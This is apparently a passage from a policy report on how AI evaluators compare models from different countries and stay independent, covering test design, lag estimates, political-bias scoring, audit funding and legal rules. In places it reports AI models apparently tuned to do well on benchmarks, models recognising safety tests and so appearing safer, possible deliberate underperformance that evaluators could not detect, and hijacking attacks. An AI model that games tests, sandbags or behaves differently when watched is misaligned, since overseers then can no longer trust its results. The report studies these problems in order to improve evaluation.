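However, Singapore can't easily make a developer act on its criticism. Huawei probably tolerated the British centre's criticism partly to keep its British customers, but Singapore, with only about six million people, is a much smaller market. If Singapore stopped buying from an American or Chinese developer after a bad report, the company would lose a prestigious customer but little revenue.

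## What makes a comparison of models built in different countries fair?

An evaluator with no preference between countries can still run a test that favours one country's models. It has to choose the questions, the instructions, the computing budget and the version of each model. A comparison is fair to the extent that differences in scores come from the models rather than from these choices. Treating every model identically doesn't guarantee this, because an instruction that works well for one model can work badly for another.

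### Choices that favour one side

Testers get higher scores from a model when they word the questions the way its developer recommends. For the mathematics problems in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 got 97.8% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, compared with 95.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The model's scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who hadn't looked it up would have reported that the American model was better.

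Fairness also depends on whether the models get equal budgets in tokens or in money. Evaluators usually limit tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attack on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An equal token limit is reasonable for measuring what each model can do in one attempt. But a criminal with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro, so a test that gave each model the same money would make the Chinese model look more dangerous.

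Price comparisons depend heavily on the reference model. UK AISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar cyber skills, and found V4 Pro about 45 times cheaper on tasks that both models always solved. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar overall ability, and found it between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the test. Both results can be accurate, so DeepSeek or a competitor could cite only the more favorable one without saying anything false.

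Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology company LatchBio, describes a possible case. Kimi K3's scores on public coding tests rivalled those of the leading American models, but on LatchBio's own tests it performed about as well as the older Opus 4.6. In many of the 2,544 runs that LatchBio recorded, Kimi K3 also reasoned about a "grader", even when there was none. These results are consistent with Moonshot having tuned the model to do well on tests, but they don't prove it, because a model can simply be better at coding than at biology.

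The tested copy of a model may differ from the one people use. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services but ran the Chinese ones on its own servers. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It also repeated two of Z.ai's published results to check that the set-up hadn't made the model perform worse. CAISI warned that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

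In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested this difference by comparing Moonshot's service with a copy of the published weights on another company's servers. But Moonshot's service also had a filter and reasoned before answering, while the copy had no filter and did not reason. If one behaved worse, a reader couldn't tell whether the host, the filter or the reasoning was responsible.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. As in the joint test of Kimi K3, CAISI switched off the developers' outer safeguards (the filters that run around a model) when it measured the abilities of American models. It switched them back on to measure how well the models resisted misuse. The Chinese models had no outer safeguards in either test, because someone who downloads a model can run it without any. The misuse test is a fair way to find out what a criminal could get from each model, but a poor way to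 find out which developer trained its model better to refuse, because the American scores also depend on the filters.

GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building a cyber-attack. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded, but it resisted attacks tailored to each model for less time than American models did. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, so every Chinese model doesn't necessarily share the weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

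### How CAISI arrived at eight months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested a lag of about two months. The two organisations mostly used different tests, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

CAISI reported nine tests in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Three of the tests account for most of the lag. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 hacking challenges. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a version that only a few outsiders may have seen.

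| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Simple average of the other six tests | 88% | 87% | 92% |

On the other six tests, V4 Pro was level with an American model released two months earlier, as DeepSeek had suggested, but it was well behind on these three.

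To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 tests, and put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 solves it 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

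CAISI then looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro. It also drew a straight line through the scores of each country's best models over time, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The tests represent general ability, and the domains matter equally.** ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine tests in its domain, so it probably counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests combined. A hospital or a software company would weight the domains differently.
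- **The same set-up draws out each model's abilities equally well.** CAISI gave every model the same token budget and the same basic software for acting as an agent. That software might suit some models better than others.
- **One number can describe a model.** The formula allows V4 Pro to be better or worse than Opus 4.6 overall, but not better at mathematics and worse at hacking, although its scores show exactly that.
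- **Missing results follow the same formula.** CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used the model of abilities to estimate the score for the full set.
- **Release dates show when an ability appeared.** Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. A Chinese model that matched o3 would be four months further behind by the earlier date. Models that developers never release don't count at all.
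- **Progress follows a straight line.** If one country has just made a sudden jump, a line fitted to several years of models will describe the current gap badly.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. That margin accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for the choice of tests.

CAISI anticipated the charge of cherry-picking and said it had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. A sceptic in Beijing could still object that the three decisive tests were missing from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking five months earlier. Adding harder tests was reasonable, because all four models scored at least 90% on the mathematics problems, which did little to show which was best. But this reason would have been easier to believe if CAISI had published the list before running the tests.

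V4 Pro's low scores on the two non-public tests are not strong evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public ones, because GPT-5.4 mini shows a similar drop. V4 Pro scored 74% on a public software test and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. The same reasoning would imply that OpenAI had also trained on test questions. More likely, PortBench is harder and both models are somewhat weaker than the best ones.

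### Other estimates of the gap

UK AISI studied how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This is not quite a comparison of countries, but the two leading open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, were both Chinese. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, from novice to expert level, and ten attempts at the simulated company network described earlier. It concluded that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

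| Evaluator | Model | Basis of comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Nine tests in five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI (UK) | V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI (UK) | V4 Pro | Simulated network | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests | About 4 months |
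| AISI (UK) | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI (UK) | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI's headline range is a little generous to V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models for cyber even then. The institute considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it didn't try to tune its set-up to them.

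Epoch AI, a research group outside government, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A lag measured in months can be imprecise. On Epoch's index, the margin of error around DeepSeek-V3.2's score covers the scores of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out about two months apart.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap depends greatly on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the Stanford problems and 39 behind on the hacking challenges. The average gap on easy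 tests shrinks towards zero as models approach full marks, even if the better model is still far ahead on hard ones.

Evaluators with different sponsors agree on some findings. The American and British governments, a private research group and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily all say the American models are ahead. China Daily's agreement is the most persuasive because its owner would prefer the opposite conclusion. The three evaluators that estimated the gap in time put it at months rather than years. CAISI and UK AISI also gave almost the same estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, both matching it to the American model Opus 4.6.

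That last agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two institutes work closely together and CAISI runs its tests on Inspect, software that UK AISI built. A flaw in Inspect could mislead both. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This result is less noticed but is better evidence, because an American government centre and a Chinese company with opposite interests got the same answer. They disagreed about the lag because they chose different tests, so neither needed to falsify a score to reach its conclusion.

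### Who decides what counts as political bias?

A test of political content, unlike a hacking challenge, needs someone to decide which answers are bad.

In December 2025, CAISI published what it called a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Its answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so readers can't compare these scores with the earlier ones.

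Ozerov (2026), who works at the evaluation company Vals AI, used a broader measure in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and placed each model on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values.

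Both evaluators found that Chinese models gave more official-sounding answers in Chinese than in English. CAISI described this as censorship, but Ozerov's results suggest that censorship is only part of the explanation. Most of the American models also became more favourable to China when he asked in the simplified characters used on the mainland, although the change was much smaller. American developers have no reason to enforce the Party's line, so some of the effect probably comes from the Chinese text that all the models train on.

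The two measures also treat refusals differently. CAISI's counts agreement with talking points, while Ozerov lets readers score a refusal as neutral, score it as fully pro-China or leave it out. This choice greatly affects the results for DeepSeek's latest model, which refuses many political questions, but barely affects those for other recent Chinese models, which rarely refuse. Forcing a yes or no answer also sometimes changed the results substantially. Models often leaned less towards China when Ozerov told them that an American company was using them, and Chinese models seemed to lean less when they worked inside software for coding agents.

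Ozerov's definition at least has an explicit point of view. But its third part would count a general preference for strong government as pro-China, and many people with no sympathy for Beijing hold that preference. CAISI's score has a different weakness, which is that a model scores worse for confirming a government's talking point even when the point is true.

Whoever writes these definitions has what Adan and colleagues call framework authority, and in both cases that was an American organisation asking only about China. A Chinese evaluator testing for compliance with Chinese law could give the same answer about Taiwan the opposite mark. Asking matching questions about American government positions would make such a test more even-handed, but it wouldn't settle which answers are right.

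Some political questions have factual answers. For example, soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model that denies this is wrong in any country. Other questions, such as whether a government should put order before free expression, depend on values. An evaluator that wants readers in both countries could report the two kinds of question separately and describe what the models said (stated the official position, gave other views, refused) without combining the descriptions into a bias score, so that a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi could apply its own standard.

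### Grading in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another because people take a long time to read thousands of transcripts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this worked in the international network's test of AI agents, which Singapore and Britain led. Two agents attempted tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two other models graded their work, and then human markers who knew the languages graded it too.

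The automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which is unsurprising because one of the two grading models supports only English, according to its developer. The true error rates may be higher than the published ones. The human markers could see the automated verdicts while they worked, which may have swayed some of them. The main measure also counted only disagreements about whether an agent had passed. If the automated verdict was that the agent had completed a fraud and the human verdict was that it had completed only part of one, both were fails and counted as agreement.

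Unreliable grading can make a model look less safe in one language than in another. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 80 of 100 tasks in both English and Kiswahili, and the grader misjudges 5% of the English results and 20% of the Kiswahili ones at random. The grader will then mark 77 tasks as safe in English and 68 in Kiswahili. An evaluator that tested American models in English and Chinese models in Mandarin could mistake this kind of grading error for a difference between the two countries' models. It therefore needs to test both groups of models in both languages and check the grader's judgments against human judgments in each.

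The scoring rules also matter. In this exercise, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task. If every refusal had counted as safe, the model that refused most often would have ranked first.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Neo Research, the private laboratory in Singapore, measured how often models recognise a test, using fictional scenarios in which someone threatens a model's goals or plans to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised the test almost 80% of the time, as Chow reports. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so 60% of the time, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 17%, according to the notice for Clement Neo's talk *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*. A few months earlier, Chinese models had hardly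 recognised such tests.

These differences could distort a comparison badly. Suppose three models all misbehave in 20% of the situations they take to be real and never when they recognise a test. A model that recognised 17% of the tests would misbehave in about 17% of all the tests. One that recognised 60% would misbehave in 8%, and one that recognised 80% would misbehave in 4%. The three models are equally dangerous, but the best at spotting tests would look about four times as safe as the worst. With Neo Research's figures, the American model would look safest.

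Real models aren't this simple, and recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. But an evaluator should publish recognition rates next to its safety results, and treat a clean result as weak evidence if the model usually recognises tests. More realistic scenarios would help, as would less artificial formats, since Ozerov found that models recognised tests much more often when he forced them to answer yes or no.

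### When can repetition replace trust?

Readers don't need to trust an institute's honesty if someone else can repeat its test. The second tester needs the same model, the same questions or new ones of equal difficulty, the settings and scoring rules, and enough computing power. The tester must also want to find mistakes. Two allied institutes that share software and staff training are less likely to catch each other's errors than two that compete.

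Open-weight models meet the hardest of these conditions, because everyone who downloads V4 Pro gets the same file, and DeepSeek can't alter or withdraw those copies. CAISI knows that a laboratory in Beijing could rerun a public test and expose a false score, so it has a reason to report honestly even if nobody reruns the test.

Secret questions, such as those in PortBench, prevent this check. But developers can't train on them, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. An evaluator can allow some checking by replacing old questions and then publishing them. It can also give a rival a random sample of the questions to run. The rival would still have to trust that the remaining questions resembled the sample, but this requires much less trust than accepting the whole result unchecked.

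Joint testing by rivals goes further, because each side can watch the other. Suppose the official in the earlier worked example thinks there is a 50% chance that an American evaluator would pass any American model, and a 50% chance that a Chinese evaluator would fail any American model. If both evaluators test the model separately and pass it, the official's belief that it is safe rises from 50% to 94%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the Chinese pass, which alone would have raised it to 90%. If the American evaluator passes the model and the Chinese one fails it, the official's belief is almost unchanged, at 49%.

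Joint testing therefore works only if the two sides can settle a disagreement. They would need to agree on the questions, budgets and scoring rules before seeing any results, run every test separately, and publish their differences along with the transcripts. They would also have to be free to disagree in public. If both governments had to approve a joint report, it could be as bland as a diplomatic communiqué. The United States and China have not run such a test.

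Closed models are much harder to retest. The developer can update or withdraw the model between tests, so a second team can't be sure it is testing the same version. CAISI's comparisons also used American models with the outer safeguards off, and ordinary customers can't get the models in that form. A developer could invite teams from both countries to test one fixed version on its premises, but the Chinese team would have to trust the company about which version it was testing, and the company would see the team's questions.

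This affects the comparison even when the Chinese model is open. A laboratory in Beijing could run V4 Pro on all 285 hacking challenges, including those for which CAISI only estimated the results. But it would need OpenAI's help to check GPT-5.5's 71% under the same conditions.

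## Which rules on money, staff and publication protect an evaluator's independence?

Rules best protect an evaluator when they stop anyone with a stake in a result from rewarding or punishing the evaluator for it. The most convincing evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers could measure the pollution that auditors should have reported.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Under the original scheme, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to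 do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, at 473 factories. About half the factories, chosen at random, came under four new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid the auditors, who all received the same fee of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the engineers. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

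Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported most factories as just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%.

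Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less on average, mostly because the worst offenders had cut back. However, the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

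The trial can't show that a central fund by itself makes evaluators honest, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on one another. A factory that could choose its auditor could still pick a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee, and a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose sharply just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised their timing.

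Repeat checks are probably the easiest part to copy for AI. One institute could rerun a random fifth of another's tests without warning. The reruns would probably miss a single falsified result, but if an institute falsified ten, there would be an 89% chance of rerunning at least one of them. A mismatch would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because two honest teams can get different results from the same model.

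Random assignment is harder to copy because only a handful of bodies can test a leading AI model for biological risks, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial.

The trial also didn't test political pressure, because the regulator wanted accurate readings. A regulator that wanted flattering readings could use its control of a central pool to pick lenient auditors. Gujarat prevented this when it extended the reforms statewide in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the trial researchers' own network, reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

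### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bond, so a general change in the bond market could not explain a difference between them.

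When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating or probably paid higher fees.

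An AI evaluator that softened its reports this much would be very hard to catch, because most of its reports would be unaffected and the rest would be only slightly too favorable. Jiang and colleagues could see the change because a second agency was rating the same bonds, which is another reason to have more than one institute test each important model.

The study doesn't show that S&P's earlier ratings were correct, since investors have interests too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that paying investors' preferences also bias ratings, though less when the rated company's investors are more sophisticated. Changing who pays can therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it, and replacing developers' money with a government's could do the same.

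### Eight rules, and the pressure each one resists

An AI safety institute could adopt rules on its money, staff, access and publications, but most of these rules help much more against one kind of pressure than against another.

| Rule | Protects mainly against | Where it is weak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or multi-year funding | Developers; to some extent the home government | A legislature can still cut the budget | A poor evaluator keeps its money for longer |
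| Fixed terms for directors | The home government and foreign governments | Ministers may still choose the director | An incompetent director is hard to replace |
| Limits on seconded staff | Foreign governments and developers | Does nothing about the institute's own ministry | Less expertise |
| Disclosure and recusal | Developers | Doesn't help if the whole institute has the conflict | Small teams lose well-informed members |
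| Right of access | Developers | National law rarely reaches a foreign company | Legal disputes and a greater risk of leaks |
| Its own computing power | Developers; to some extent foreign governments | Doesn't help with closed models | Expensive hardware that ages quickly |
| Methods fixed in advance | All three, once testing starts | Pressure while the institute is planning | Less room to follow up surprises |
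| Publication by default | All three, especially the home government | Officials can stretch a security exception | Friction with developers, and some risk of helping attackers |

### Money and computing power

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the paper's spending figures, this came to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period, and all assessors would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with them.

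The proposal would stop assessors from losing contracts because of harsh reports. Its weakness is that Koivula and Tlaie suggest the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves companies considerable room to decide that it isn't appropriate. If the companies had approved the people running the fund, those people could also favour undemanding assessors, even if no company asked them to. Choosing at random among qualified assessors would help, as it did in Gujarat, but not much if only two bodies qualify.

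A voluntary fund also depends on its largest contributors. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a bad report, the assessors would lose a fifth of their budget. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but a government would have to collect it and could then threaten to withhold the money.

A public institute can get similar protection from a budget that the legislature approves several years ahead. The protection is only partial, because a later legislature can reverse the decision. But it would have to do so openly, whereas a minister who controls an annual budget can put pressure on the institute just by hinting at a cut. A multi-year budget also gives a foreign government less to gain from pressuring the minister, who can't promise a quick cut.

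The amount of funding also matters. In Gujarat, auditors would have lost money doing an honest audit at the old fee. An AI institute that can afford only two days of testing on each model will miss problems, so its results will tend to be reassuring however independent it is.

Under Gujarat's current scheme, polluters pay for their own audits. Iraq's oil paid for UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected the country for banned weapons, and Huawei paid for the centre in Banbury that examined its equipment. These cases suggest that an evaluator can take money from the party it examines and stay independent if that party can't choose the evaluator or vary the payment. A ministry that can change an evaluator's public funding each year may have more influence over it than a developer that pays a fixed levy.

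An institute that owns its computers doesn't need a developer's free credits, but it does need money for the hardware, usually from its home government. An institute with a limited budget might do better to own enough computers to run its most important tests and rent the rest, so that a cancelled contract would delay its work without ending it.

### Directors and staff

A director with a seven-year term would outlast most ministers, but the rule also needs to specify who can end the term and on what grounds, because a fixed term did not keep José Bustani in office at the OPCW. A national law could require an independent hearing, which Bustani never had, before a dismissal takes effect.

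Appointment is harder to protect than removal, because a government that can't remove a critical director can still appoint a timid one. A legislature could share the choice through a public confirmation vote, though this might make the appointment partisan. Limiting directors to a single long term would at least remove the incentive to please ministers in the final year in the hope of reappointment.

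An evaluator may limit secondments because seconded staff depend on another employer for their careers. UNMOVIC hired most of its inspectors as UN employees for this reason, and lost experience as a result. An AI institute would probably lose more because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies. A complete ban would therefore be a mistake. A more sensible rule would let a specialist on loan from a developer build tools and explain how models work, but not score that developer's models or approve the report. The same rule could apply to officials on loan from a foreign government when the institute tests their country's models.

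Rules on disclosure and recusal address the ties that remain. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for an AI company may still hold shares they can't yet sell. They should disclose those shares and take no part in testing that company's models. SecureBio, one of the evaluators Anthropic uses, states in its public reports how each assessment was funded, including when it received no funding. It accepts payment from companies for some work, but never on terms that depend on the results.

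Disclosure is popular because it is easy, but the experiments with doctors described earlier suggest that busy readers often give it little attention. It also doesn't prevent selective reporting, since even a complete list of shareholdings doesn't reveal which evaluation runs were left out. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, treats selective reporting as a danger even in technically rigorous work.

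Recusal works when an individual has a conflict of interest, but not when the whole institute has one, because a state institute can't withdraw from every test that matters to its own government.

### Access, methods and publication

A right of access would let an institute demand a model and the relevant records rather than request them. The European Commission has proposed giving itself access up to the level a company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the proposal because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles. The group cited METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up could not reliably detect a model deliberately underperforming.

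Companies will still argue about particular requests, so a right of access needs someone to settle disputes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest requiring a company that objects to offer an alternative, after which an impartial arbitrator would make a binding decision. They also recommend letting evaluators issue a formal finding of insufficient evidence. This is a good idea, because otherwise a developer could avoid a fail by handing over too little for a verdict.

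Wider access also exposes developers' confidential information to more people. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body vet evaluators' security, and an evaluator that mishandled confidential material could lose its licence. These rules would cost developers less than a leak would, but small evaluators might struggle to afford the necessary precautions. For models already on the market, a more modest protection might be enough. Bommasani and colleagues support "safe harbors", which protect evaluators who test in good faith from legal retaliation.

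Fixing methods in advance stops people from changing the test after they have seen the score. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator write a plan before testing that sets out the question, model version, methods and evidence needed, and that it record and justify any later change. An institute that keeps its test questions secret can still commit to them in advance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of questions. The code doesn't reveal the questions, but an auditor who later sees the file can use it to confirm that nobody has altered them.

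Testers may stick to their plan even when a model does something unexpected. UK AISI found its most important result of 2026 by accident, in an exercise meant to measure something else. Kalkar and colleagues address this risk by letting evaluators explore, as long as their reports separate the planned tests from the later ones. Readers can then treat an unplanned finding as a good reason for another test.

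Of the eight rules, publication by default probably does the most to protect the institute's independence from its own government. The institute would have to publish each result within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, unless someone gave a written reason that fell under a narrow exception. The exception would cover instructions for carrying out an attack, but not embarrassment to a minister or a developer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends that evaluators document their methods, the model's configuration and their uncertainty, but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

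Officials can interpret a security exception too broadly, so it matters who applies it. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information in a draft, but doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. It also says whether any cuts affect its conclusions. A public institute would need the same protection from its ministry, perhaps through a small panel of people with security clearance who don't report to the minister.

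The institute should also publish a notice whenever it withholds a whole report, giving the model, the date of the test and the party that asked for secrecy. In the earlier example of a centre that published only its Chinese results, readers would then know that ten American reports had been withheld and could ask why.

Some results have to stay partly secret, but different readers can receive different versions. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and also to a regulator when the company has to fix something. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. The company could respond, fix the problem and ask for a new test, but any remaining disagreement would stay on the record.

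### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

Independent evaluators have begun to write some of these rules down. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Its lead author was Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations, and staff of METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND spoke at its launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*.

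As Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1, an evaluator must at least be able to send a model any query it likes, and ideally have access to the model's internals. It needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard adds conditions on conflicts of interest, openness about methods and the protection of dangerous information.

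The standard gives evaluators a reason to refuse bad terms. If the best-known evaluators all insist on the same minimum, a developer that allows only five days for an evaluation and demands a veto will find fewer evaluators willing to accept. The standard is less useful for predicting whether an evaluator will stay independent. Adan and colleagues point out that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing, and that it applies to a specific evaluation. An institute could meet every condition and still lose its director, budget and model access a month later.

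*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, is more ambitious. It recommends Level 1, the lowest of the four assurance levels described earlier, as a baseline for developers of advanced AI in general, and recommends that the leading companies soon aim for Level 2. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine both its models and the company as a whole, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models.

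The levels would make it harder to present a brief test as a thorough one. A developer could still advertise that it had "passed an independent audit", but readers could ask which level it had passed. An audit would also expire when the assumptions behind it stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. They call for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and for an urgent search for alternatives to having the audited company pay. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval over the new body's standards. This arrangement would help against lax auditors that want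 to please developers, but would also give the government a new way to influence what every auditor looks for.

### Who chooses, pays and licenses under American law

American lawmakers have started to turn these ideas into law. California and Illinois have passed laws, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER AI Act. So far, lawmakers have left developers largely free to choose their own evaluators.

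| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted in September 2026 | Enacted in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Who must have an evaluation | Nobody | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, every year | Very large developers of advanced AI, every six months |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anyone who wants an evaluation | The developer | Presumably the developer, among licensed bodies |
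| Who pays | Presumably whoever asks for it | The developer, which commissions the audit | Presumably the developer |
| Who licenses evaluators | California's Government Operations Agency | No named authority | The Department of Commerce |

California has created a designation for evaluators that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". This may help buyers tell a serious evaluator from a marketing firm, but developers don't have to use a designated evaluator, so a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to.

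Illinois will require the largest developers to commission audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (Kalkar et al., MINT Research, 2026). The law says that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies, but the paper found nothing in it that gives anyone the authority to decide who qualifies. The developer pays the auditor's fee, so if "financially independent" only rules out owning shares, an audit firm could earn half its income from one developer and still qualify.

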